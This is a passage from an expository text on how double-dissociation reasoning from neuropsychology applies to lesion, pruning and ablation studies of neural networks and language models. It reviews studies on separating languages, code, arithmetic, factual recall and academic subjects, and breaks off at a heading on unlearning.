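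Arguments of this kind have overturned theories. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) recounts a case from memory research. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted this theory. After brain surgery, he could still repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. Patient KF, after a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard of such a patient, he replied that it was "theoretically impossible". HM's case had left open whether long-term memory depended on the short-term store. KF's case showed that it did not, at least for the kind of store that digit tests measure.

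Neuropsychologists gave much less weight to patients who had lost two abilities together, because a single stroke can destroy two separate systems if they lie side by side in the brain. A large off-diagonal value in a damage matrix is the same kind of joint loss. By the standards of neuropsychology, the matrix is therefore better evidence that two capabilities are partly separate than that they share structure.

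### What the inference assumes

Written out, the argument from KT and WB to two reading routes needs four premises:

1. All normal readers have the same arrangement of parts, so two patients can count as two injuries to one system.
2. Damage only takes something away, and the undamaged parts carry on as before.
3. An injury can disable one part and miss another.
4. If two injuries impair two tasks in opposite ways, each task must depend on a part that the other doesn't need.

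Comparing KT with WB assumes that their brains were arranged the same way before injury, and they may not have been. The assumption does hold for copies of one trained model, because the copies are identical until they are damaged.

Ablation also fits the idea that damage only subtracts, since it leaves the remaining weights unchanged, but unlearning doesn't, because it is further training. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that letting a damaged network relearn its task could create a dissociation, destroy one or reverse its direction. When the network had plenty of spare units, relearning repaired all the damage and left no dissociation. An unlearning method that also trains on a retain set damages and repairs the network at the same time, so its side effects may depend as much on what was easy to relearn as on what the removal damaged.

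Whether damage can hit one part and miss another depends on who aims it. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which long multiplication has a module of 100 units and long division has another 100. Removing 10 units at random would hit the multiplication module and miss the division module about 5 per cent of the time. Removing 50 would do so about once in five million attempts. The modules would be real, but nobody would find them by large random lesions, so a failure to find a double dissociation is weak evidence of sharing. (Brains are kinder to the method, because neurons with a common function often sit together.)

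The premise that opposite impairments require separate parts has attracted most of the criticism, and it fails in several ways.

### One resource, two curves

Suppose two tasks rely on the same system. Performance on Task I stays high until more than half of the system is gone and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily as damage increases. Patient A has mild damage and patient B has severe damage.

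| Damage to the one system (invented figures) | Score on Task I | Score on Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent (patient A) | 95 | 70 |
| 80 per cent (patient B) | 5 | 20 |

Two patients can appear to show a double dissociation, with patient A better at Task I and patient B better at Task II, when they really differ only in the amount of damage. Shallice called this a resource artefact. It also occurs in simulations. Bullinaria damaged a network trained on regular and irregular patterns, and mild damage affected irregular patterns that were common in training less than regular ones that were rare. Severe damage reversed the order.

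Comparing the two patients on the same task can reveal this artefact. Patient A does better than patient B on both tasks here, as we would expect if A's damage were milder. Davies describes a stricter test, proposed by Shallice, in which each patient must do better than the other on one of the two tasks. Damage to a single resource cannot produce that result if losing more of the resource never improves a score. KT and WB appear to meet this test. KT could read made-up words that WB could not, and WB read 90 per cent of real words while KT read fewer than half of the irregular ones.

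In a damage matrix, the stricter test compares values within a column instead of along a row. The invented matrix for virology and biology passes because each subject was damaged most by its own removal, so the two removals can't be weaker and stronger versions of the same damage. Yet in the crude model behind those figures, virology shared most of its structure with biology. Passing the test therefore shows that each subject has some structure of its own, but not how much they share.

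Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, describes an extreme case. Two tasks could use almost entirely the same mechanism, apart from one tiny component specific to each. Damaging these components separately would produce an arbitrarily strong double dissociation. Chater compares this to food allergies. If one person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, someone who knew no anatomy might conclude that people have a separate digestive system for each food.

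### When one process looks like two

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. It can do this by helping one task and hindering the other. Davies describes a network simulation by Christopher Kello and colleagues that behaves this way. After training, they changed only the gain, a number that multiplies the inputs to the network's hidden units (the units between input and output). With the gain turned down, the network handled new items better than exceptions to the rules, and with the gain turned up, the reverse was true.

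Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a different pattern, called reversed association. Suppose three removals leave scores of 90 and 90, 60 and 60, and 75 and 40 on two tasks. From the first removal to the second, both scores fall. From the second to the third, one rises and the other falls. A single process would always move the scores in the same direction if it helped both tasks, or always in opposite directions if it helped one and hindered the other. The three results include both kinds of change, so they rule out a single process.

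This argument holds only if more of the process always pushes a given task's score in the same direction. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, also show that a reversed association doesn't prove that two processes are independent. In their counterexample, a task's score is the sum of two processes, p and −p², the second of which is determined by the first. As p increases, this score rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls, while the score of another task that equals p keeps rising. The data would therefore show a reversed association even though only one quantity was free to vary.

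Reversed association would show that a language model uses more than one process, which few people doubt. It would not show whether those processes are independent or how much they share.

### Why small networks misled people

Bullinaria and Chater's networks had eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. The main rule was to copy a string of eight binary digits. Under a sub-rule, the network had to flip the last three digits if the first four were 0000 or 1111. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 the sub-rule.

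Removing one hidden unit from a trained network caused errors on 0.9 per cent of the main-rule strings and 50 per cent of the sub-rule strings. Removing a different hidden unit caused errors on 50 per cent of the main-rule strings and 25 per cent of the sub-rule strings. Cutting a single connection caused errors on 41.5 per cent of the main-rule strings and none of the sub-rule strings. A neuropsychologist could easily have inferred from these results that the network had separate modules for the two rules.

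Bullinaria and Chater suspected that the networks were too small. Each output sums the contributions from all the hidden units, some positive and some negative. In a small network, one contribution can exceed the total because the others partly cancel it. Removing that unit may then flip the answer for reasons that have little to do with any identifiable function. Bullinaria later compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on a similar task. Many individual contributions exceeded the total with 30 units, but very few did with 100.

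As the networks grew, the double dissociations became single ones, in which regular patterns always survived damage better than irregular ones when both were equally frequent. This is because regular patterns call for similar weight changes during training. These changes reinforce one another and move the network's outputs for regular patterns further from the point where an answer flips, so it takes more damage to flip them. Bullinaria found that a network needed tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units for its task before the small-network effects disappeared.

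Even a large network can produce a crossover. Bullinaria obtained one in a network with 100 hidden units by showing it irregular patterns about 30 times as often as regular ones. Removing the right number of units then caused one impairment, and removing the right number of connections caused the opposite one. This takes careful balancing, but the difference in frequency is realistic, since irregular words in real languages tend to be common.

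Rare opposite cases also turn up by chance if someone runs enough lesions. Davies describes an experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained one network to form plurals and past tenses and then damaged it 13,720 times, each time removing a random 1 per cent of the connections. By a strict criterion, 126 of the damaged networks kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, while one did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe such cases as the tails of a bell curve. Reporting only the most striking patients, or only the most striking pairs from a damage matrix with two thousand cells, would show those tails and leave out the rest of the curve.

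It is unclear whether a language model counts as small or large in this sense, because it has far more units than any of these networks but also uses them for far more tasks. The earlier finding that five attention heads accounted for much of a Llama model's performance on school maths suggests that individual parts can still matter a lot. The networks' robustness to random damage is also weak evidence of what happens when an experimenter deliberately targets the most influential parts.

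### Plaut's network and the word "module"

The best-known counterexample to the classic inference concerns two patients with a milder double dissociation. Patient CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while patient PW read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. In 1995, David Plaut reproduced the pattern in a network that mapped written words to their meanings. A forward pathway produced a rough version of the meaning, and a feedback loop through "clean-up" units then refined it.

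Davies reports that removing 20 per cent of the connections in the forward pathway mainly harmed abstract words, while removing 70 per cent of those in the loop mainly harmed concrete words. Both pathways handled every word. The difference arose because Plaut had given concrete words more features of meaning, so the loop learned to correct them more strongly during training. A poorer first version from the forward pathway therefore harmed them less. Abstract words got less help from the loop and depended more on the forward pathway.

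Bullinaria argues that, once the terms are defined, Plaut's "Double dissociation without modularity" agrees with the finding that double dissociations disappear in large networks, despite its title. Plaut's lesions hit two places that do different jobs, and each kind of word relies more on a different one. Whether those places count as modules depends on the definition of "module", a word Bullinaria would prefer that everyone stop using.

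This seems right for the two sets of simulations, but Plaut's example is still a serious problem for measuring shared structure. Abstract and concrete words shared both pathways completely and differed only in how much they relied on each. A damage matrix would have recorded that difference, and a reader could have mistaken it for a lack of sharing.

A double dissociation may even come from the training data. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained copies of one network to form past tenses. An intact network with full training data learned all the verbs perfectly. When they removed 80 per cent of the connections before training, the network got 75 per cent of regular verbs and 22 per cent of exceptions right. When they instead left the connections intact but hid the regular ending 60 per cent of the time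 during training, it got 38 per cent of regular verbs and 97 per cent of exceptions right. Unlearning also causes damage through training, so opposite side effects from two forget sets could reflect the content of the texts more than how the model had stored the skills.

### A test against known structure

Most of these simulations show that the inference can fail. In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) asked how closely damage follows structure when the structure is known. They trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task, then removed the hidden units one at a time by setting their activation to zero. To find out what each unit responded to in the intact networks, they grouped the input patterns that produced similar activation in it.

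On average, a network had two or three units that could each be removed without causing errors, and almost five that affected the two rules about equally. Another five or so mattered more for the sub-rule, and about four more for the main rule. Double dissociations were therefore easy to find within a single network.

Medler and colleagues compared each unit's role in one network with the damage caused by removing it. Ten units each tracked a single input digit. For nine of these, removing the unit raised the error rate on the main rule by 25 to 43 percentage points more than on the sub-rule. Three other units responded to the sub-rule's special patterns, and removing any of them raised the error rate on the sub-rule by 31 to 50 points more than on the main rule. The remaining three had no role that the researchers could interpret, and removing them made little or no difference.

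They also found that the variance of a unit's activation, their measure of how specialised the unit was, accounted for 78 per cent of the differences in errors between units (R² = 0.78). This result is less impressive than the unit-by-unit comparison, because a unit whose activation barely changes can't carry much information, so removing it should do less harm whichever task it served.

The mismatch appeared in a separate network, which had nine hidden units and judged logical arguments. Removing unit H6 caused 192 errors, all on arguments containing "Not both ... and", while removing unit H5 caused the same number, all on arguments containing "If ... then". This was a very clean double dissociation, but in the intact network H5 also responded to "Not both ... and", which the lesion results did not reveal. Other units may have compensated for the loss of H5 on those arguments, or the network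 may never have used that part of H5's signal. Removing one unit at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

The match between damage and structure also depended on the type of unit. The logic network with H5 and H6 used units that respond most strongly to a narrow range of inputs, and the R² between activation variance and total errors was 0.81. In a second logic network, which used the standard units of the time, the R² was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation requires some specialisation inside the network, but that behaviour after damage is a poor guide to exactly what the specialised parts do.

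### Lesions in a circuit and a microprocessor

Engineered devices test this inference more strictly, because their designers know what every part is for. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, used a flip-flop, a circuit of seven logic gates that stores one binary digit. Depending on a control signal, it either repeats each incoming digit or holds on to the last one. Five lesions abolished only the repeating, nine abolished only the holding, and 16 abolished both. The circuit is more accurately described as a stage that lets the input through or blocks it, followed by a stage that stores it, and both tasks need both stages. The double dissociation instead favored the more obvious description, in which each task has its own module and a switch chooses between them.

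Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a similar lesion study on a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, in some cases only Donkey Kong.

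Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations that any program might use, such as adding two numbers. A transistor could be essential to Donkey Kong because the game happens to need that transistor's operation to start, and a fourth game might need the same operation.

The lesions correctly showed that the three games share much of the chip's hardware and that Donkey Kong needs some transistors that the other two don't. The mistake is to treat the games as the chip's natural functions. A damage matrix can lead to the same mistake if its columns are broad exams. A school maths problem, for example, requires reading, planning and arithmetic, so two exams on unrelated subjects may appear to share structure because both contain arithmetic.

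As a remedy, Jonas and Kording suggest testing behaviours that isolate a single operation. If the chip only repeated the same arithmetic operation, they argue, lesions would be much more informative. They add that such tasks are extremely difficult to design for a brain. Such tasks are probably easier to design for language models, where an experimenter can compare two sums that differ by one digit, as Han and colleagues did. But the results then concern addition or subject–verb agreement, and someone who wants to know about virology has to work out which operations it requires.

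### Evidence instead of proof

Davies accepts nearly all of these counterexamples but still defends the method. In Davies's view, neuropsychologists were making an inference to the best explanation, as other scientists do, and never needed a rule that a double dissociation proves separate modules. Evidence can support a theory without excluding every rival. Network simulations help by supplying serious rival explanations to consider.

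How strongly a double dissociation supports separate routes depends on how much more likely it is with two routes than with one. In Plunkett and Bandelow's single-route simulation, the chance that two randomly damaged networks would form a strict double dissociation between regular and irregular verbs is 2 × (126 ÷ 13,720) × (1 ÷ 13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. The comparison also needs the probability for a similar network with two separate routes. If that probability were higher, observing a double dissociation would favour separate routes, even though a single route can also produce one.

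Davies illustrates the calculation with a cartoon brain that has two locations. Suppose a single system produces a double dissociation in one pair of patients in a thousand. If there are two routes, assume an even chance that they sit in separate locations and an even chance that both are spread over the whole brain. Spread-out routes also give a rate of one in a thousand. Separate routes give one in ten if the patients' injuries are in different places, and none if they are in the same place. With no information about the injuries, the probability under the two-route theory is

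½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255,

which is 25.5 times the probability under the single-system theory. Learning that the injuries were in different places raises the ratio to 50.5. Even so, someone who began by thinking a single system 100 times as likely would still favour it by about four to one after the first result, or two to one after learning the locations.

It also makes sense to read a damage matrix this way. A large off-diagonal value supports shared structure only to the extent that such values are rarer without sharing, and random removals are one way to estimate how rare they are. Davies's defence weakens the original claim, though. A double dissociation can still be evidence for separate parts, but the size of the effect no longer measures how separate they are.

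### Removing parts in combination

Chater gives another example in which single lesions fail to reveal shared parts. People normally use their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write. Someone who injures both legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The two injuries produce a perfect double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same limbs, entirely because each task has a backup for a different limb.

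Removing parts in combination can expose backups. For example, losing the use of either hand alone doesn't stop a person from picking fruit, because the other hand can do it, but losing both does. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members, is one way to summarise the results of many such combinations. Researchers start with every part missing and restore the parts one by one, noting how much each one improves the score. A part's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders.

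To pick fruit, a person needs the legs and at least one hand. The legs, right hand and left hand can be restored in six possible orders. The legs complete a working set in the four orders where at least one hand is already back, so their value is 4/6. Each hand completes the set in one order, so its value is 1/6. Writing has the same structure, except that the right hand is essential and the chair is a backup for the legs.

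| Task | Measure | Right hand | Legs | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Loss from removing this part alone | 1 | 0 | 0 (chair) |
| Writing | Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 (chair) |
| Fruit-picking | Loss from removing this part alone | 0 | 1 | 0 (left hand) |
| Fruit-picking | Shapley value | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 (left hand) |

The Shapley values show that the right hand and the legs contribute to both tasks, in different proportions, whereas single lesions suggest that the tasks have nothing in common. The same analysis could show whether unit H5 in the logic network contributes to "Not both ... and" when other units are missing.

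The method credits a part for what it could do as well as for what it normally does. The left hand gets 1/6 for fruit-picking even if the person never uses it while the right hand is healthy. This is useful to someone who wants to remove a dangerous skill and needs to know about the backups, but it may be a flaw if the goal is to describe the intact model.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The logic network's nine hidden units have 512 combinations, which a computer can test quickly. Twenty parts have more than a million, and a language model may have a thousand attention heads. Researchers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, or group the parts into larger blocks or subspaces (double dissociations can occur between subspaces too). But most orders pass through stages where half the model is missing. A language model in that state may fail at everything,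 and we would then learn little about how its skills overlap when it works.

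## Which skills come apart when parts of a language model are cut out?

In 2023, the independent researcher Nicholas Pochinkov tried to measure how far pruning could separate one of a language model's skills from another. The models were Meta's OPT and Galactica, which are weak by current standards, and the skills were predicting the next token in general text, in computer code, and in Python code. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

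### Pruning trajectories

Pochinkov pruned the models in steps. Each step measured how often every neuron was active on code and on general text, removed the neurons whose activity was most skewed toward code, and retested the model on both. Plotting accuracy on code against accuracy on general text gives a pruning trajectory, which starts in the top right corner, where both skills are intact, and ends in the bottom left, where both are lost. Removing random neurons harms both skills at about the same rate, so this baseline roughly follows the diagonal. If the skills were perfectly separable, the path would drop straight down until no coding ability was left, and general accuracy would fall only after that.

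The separability score comes from the area under the path. On Pochinkov's scale, the diagonal has an area of 1, and perfect separation gives an area of 0 or 2, depending on which skill disappears first. The score, as a percentage, is 100 × |1 − area|.

Suppose a model loses 80 per cent of its accuracy on code while losing 10 per cent on general text, and both then decline in a straight line to zero. The area is 0.3, so the skills count as 70 per cent separable. A second model that loses all its accuracy on code while losing 30 per cent on general text gets the same score. The first model would suit someone who only wanted to weaken the coding skill, but removing the skill entirely would do less damage to general text in the second.

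By this measure, code and general text were about 65 to 75 per cent separable in the larger models and 45 to 65 per cent in the smaller ones. Python was much harder to separate from code in general, at about 20 to 35 per cent in the larger models and at most 20 per cent in the smaller ones. Pruning the MLP (feed-forward) blocks worked better than pruning attention, and Pochinkov tentatively concluded that MLP neurons are more task-specific.

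Pochinkov also listed several weaknesses. Predicting the next token is only a proxy for a skill. The general text contained some code, which probably made code and general text look less separable than they were. The percentage does not correct for how far random pruning strays from the diagonal. Most importantly, the percentage depends on the pruning technique, so a low value could mean either that the skills share structure or that the technique is poor.

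Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) repeated the experiment on more models in *Dissecting Language Models*. They scored each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation on code by its average absolute activation on general text. They removed 2 per cent of the neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after every step, because other parts of a network can compensate for the missing ones. In the largest OPT model, reducing accuracy on code by 80 per cent also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20 per cent. When perplexity rose 64-fold on code, it doubled on general text, which gives a collateral damage ratio of log 2 ÷ log 64, or 0.17.

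They also compared MLP neurons with attention neurons. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

| Model | Pruning MLP neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

The advantage of MLP neurons disappears in Pythia, the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, since it should encourage a network to keep spare copies of them. They now suspect it makes neurons more specialised. The four models also differ in their data and design, so comparing them can't settle this, but the contrast between MLP blocks and attention may depend on how the model was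 trained.

In a third study, *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) pruned Mistral 7B separately for each of 19 kinds of text, until its accuracy on that text had fallen by about 20 per cent. They then built a damage matrix by testing every pruned model on the other texts and on the subjects of the MMLU exam. Pruning for biomedical abstracts reduced the professional medicine score to 62 per cent of its original value, but pruning for legal opinions left the professional law score unchanged. Pruning for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 per cent of its original value, a larger drop than pruning for the proceedings themselves, which reduced it to 78 per cent. Pruning for the proceedings left accuracy on philosophy papers at 98 per cent of its original value. The proceedings are in many languages, so pruning for philosophy may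 have removed something the model needs for text that isn't in English.

Small entries in this matrix mean little. The abstract algebra score rose to 118 per cent of its original value after one of the code removals, which is probably noise in a short exam. Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in an untrained, randomly initialised copy of the network. The overlaps between the neurons selected for different kinds of text correlated with those in the trained model, which they interpret as training refining existing structure. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain similar words, which activate the same neurons in any network. If so, the overlap between neurons selected by activation partly measures how similar the texts are.

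### One language at a time

Later studies chose neurons in a similar way but subtracted the damage caused by a random cut. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using text in English, Spanish, Chinese and code. They first excluded the 0.1 per cent of neurons that were most active overall, because removing those harms everything. Then, for each kind of text, they zeroed the 2 per cent of MLP neurons with the largest share of their activity on that kind.

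The damage fell almost entirely on the target. Averaged over the four kinds of text, the loss per token on the target rose by 1.82 to 3.37 more than under the random cut, depending on the model. On the other three kinds, the average difference was between −0.06 and 0.006. In Mistral 7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 on Chinese, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000, and by 0.013 on English.

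It is less clear what the model lost. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, where the model turns its internal state into words. A model that can't produce Chinese characters will predict Chinese text very badly even if it still processes its meaning correctly. These results show that the last stages are separate for the two languages, which could still share a great deal of the earlier processing.

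Other ways of choosing the parts lead to the same pattern. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing two features for a language raised the loss on that language much more than on others. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several French features together harmed French more than expected from removing each one separately, but had no such extra effect on other languages.

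The separation isn't complete, because some neurons are used for several languages. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) distinguishes neurons specific to one language from "language-related" neurons that a few languages share. Switching off both groups hurt the target language more than switching off the specific neurons alone. It still did little harm to any one other language, apparently because the target language shares only a few of these neurons with each. A damage matrix can therefore have small off-diagonal entries even when a language shares many neurons in total.

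Researchers have partly separated the neurons a model uses for a language from those it uses for the culture of its speakers. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing the neurons tied to a culture in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity most on text about that culture. Neurons tied to the culture but not to its language accounted for about 76 per cent of that increase, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

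### Lesions to what languages share

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for weights shared across languages as well as weights specific to one. They trained copies of six models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on novels in English, Chinese and French. They defined a weight's importance for a language as its size multiplied by the summed size of its gradients during that training. The "core" was the 1 per cent of weights with the highest total importance across the three languages. Each language's own region was the 1 per cent of weights that ranked highest for that language relative to the other two. They set the chosen weights to zero, taking the same share from each component of each layer to spread the damage across layers.

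Removing the core from Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity on a standard English test from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary would have given a perplexity of only roughly 150,000. The internal representations of the three languages, which had formed distinct clusters, largely merged, and classifiers that predict grammatical properties from those representations did worse in all three languages.

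In their main test, Cui and colleagues measured how well each model's activations predicted brain activity recorded from 112 people as they listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the core lowered the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 60 per cent. Removing one language's own region had a smaller effect, which was largest for native speakers of that language. Removing the English or French region also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers, as one would expect if related languages share more structure.

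As a control, Cui and colleagues removed random weights. They think this makes it less likely that the core result reflects only the loss of weights, but accept that it doesn't rule out a general breakdown. They suggest varying the size of the lesion and comparing lesions that do equal harm to language modelling. The definition of the core is also a problem because it adds up importance over languages, so a weight can qualify by mattering enormously to only one language or by being one of the few that every computation depends on. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active neurons to avoid the second possibility. The core lesion shows that these models can't work without a small set of weights, which is a much weaker finding than a common mechanism for grammar.

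### Arithmetic, facts and logic

In their curvature experiment, Merullo and colleagues removed parts of weight matrices without targeting a particular skill. They recorded the activations entering each matrix and the gradients at its output, and found the main directions of each. Every pairing of an activation direction with a gradient direction is a possible component of the matrix, and the product of the two directions' strengths estimates the curvature along that component. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B.

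The cut removed most recitation of memorised text and impaired arithmetic and factual recall, but logical reasoning survived. Recall suffered mainly when the model had to supply the fact itself. With a source text in the prompt, scores on factual questions stayed at 93 to 99 per cent of their original level. The cut also impaired recall of rare facts much more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city barely changed.

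Merullo and colleagues compared their cut with BalancedSubnet, an older method that learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model forgets given passages but not other text. The two methods did similar harm to general text prediction but had quite different side effects, as these accuracies (in per cent) show.

| Test | Original model | Curvature cut | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
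| School maths (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with the source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

If arithmetic depended on the machinery for recitation, both methods should have damaged it badly. The curvature cut lowered the maths score by a third, but BalancedSubnet lowered it by only about a tenth. This is some evidence against the dependence, but it is weak because BalancedSubnet removed less recitation overall. Of the famous quotations that neither method had targeted, the model still recited 60 per cent exactly after BalancedSubnet and 16 per cent after the curvature cut.

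The authors infer that logical reasoning uses mechanisms shared across many kinds of text, while arithmetic and recall rely on specialised directions that few texts use, though they call this explanation speculative. A rarely used direction could hold a memorised sum, but it could equally be part of a precise, general method for addition.

Removing whole layers also harms maths more than recall. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) zeroed one layer at a time in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Losing a critical layer lowered maths scores by 60 to 80 per cent, whereas the largest drops on trivia questions were 10 to 30 per cent. The paper attributes this difference to mathematical reasoning taking place in specific layers.

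But this is a single dissociation, and the difference in difficulty between the tasks could produce it. Suppose a maths problem takes 20 steps and a trivia question takes one, and that removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 90 per cent. The trivia score falls from 99 to 90 per cent, but the maths score falls from 82 per cent (0.99²⁰) to 12 per cent (0.9²⁰), even though the cut did the same harm to every step.

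Single-step arithmetic avoids much of this problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identifies neurons that are important for arithmetic written as symbols, code and word problems, then selects those shared by all three formats. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages in the late MLP blocks quickly destroyed the arithmetic, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping only 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer in those blocks, with attention and the earlier layers intact, nearly restored the full model's performance. The model therefore uses a common set of neurons for the same operation in all three formats.

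That may help explain an odd result from Armstrong and colleagues. They also tested their cut models on GSM8K, whose problems are in ordinary English. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a random cut.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
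| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

The test had only 150 problems and one random cut per model, so differences of about five points could easily be chance. The Qwen model did better after the random cut than before it. Removing code neurons had an effect well above five points in every model. The effect of removing Chinese neurons from the Llama model also looks too large to be chance, and the authors suggest that this model learned some of its maths from Chinese text.

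After the curvature cut, OLMo's score on the maths part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, but its computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent. Computer science questions require facts and explanations as well as calculation, so answering them may depend on the shared neurons much less than writing or running code does.

### Kinds of reasoning and school subjects

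In the widest test of separation so far, Han and colleagues removed the top neurons for each of 46 tasks and measured the damage to the other tasks, using six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks fall into four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains.

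| Domain of the neurons removed | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing any set of neurons of that size should harm performance in both columns, so background damage can't explain these gaps. The pattern also held in each model individually and when the researchers replaced the missing activations with zeros or averages. Models that lost language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before, while removing neurons for physical reasoning led them to write fluent sentences with wrong conclusions.

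However, the way Han and colleagues choose neurons favours finding that skills are separate. They look for neurons whose activation changes between two nearly identical questions with different answers. A neuron that helps the model recognise a sum, and responds equally to "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", scores near zero no matter how much the model needs it. The method therefore never removes neurons that many tasks share in this way. The matrix shows that the neurons that decide between answers differ across domains, but the domains could still share much else.

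School subjects are much harder to remove separately. Armstrong and colleagues applied their method to quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points on average and on the others by 3 to 8 points, and the ratio between the two never exceeded 2.4. No neuron had more than 60 per cent of its activity in one subject. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85 per cent of the time, so the model represented the differences between subjects without having separate neurons for each.

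They conclude that separate groups of neurons form only where the training texts use different tokens, as Chinese and English do, but this seems too strong. Questions about objects and questions about people are both in everyday English, and Han and colleagues found about four times as much damage within each of those domains as outside it. The two studies differ in model size, in how they choose neurons, and in their tests. Each of Han and colleagues' tasks isolates one kind of judgement, while a biomedical exam mixes recall, reading and some calculation. In this the exam is like a video game on the old microprocessor, which needed many of the chip's basic operations.

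### Separations that recur

The best-supported separation is between languages. It appears whether researchers remove neurons chosen by activation, autoencoder features, or weights chosen by gradients, and it appears in models from several developers. It is also a double dissociation, since removing either Chinese or English spares the other. Code separates from general text almost as reliably, in models from OPT to Mistral, but removing code tends to damage arithmetic too.

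The evidence for separating arithmetic from logic is weaker. The curvature cut damaged arithmetic and spared logic, but none of these experiments damaged logic while sparing arithmetic. Han and colleagues grouped both skills in one domain, so their domain average doesn't show how much an arithmetic cut harms logic. The evidence for separating arithmetic from factual recall is similarly limited. Removing a layer harms arithmetic more than recall, the curvature cut harms both, and no cut here has removed recall while leaving arithmetic intact.

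Academic subjects are the hardest to separate by cutting out neurons. In Mistral 7B, a cut targeting biomedical abstracts lowered the score for professional medicine, but it also lowered the scores for medical genetics, nutrition and clinical knowledge by about a quarter or more.

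## How does damage spread when a model unlearns a subject?

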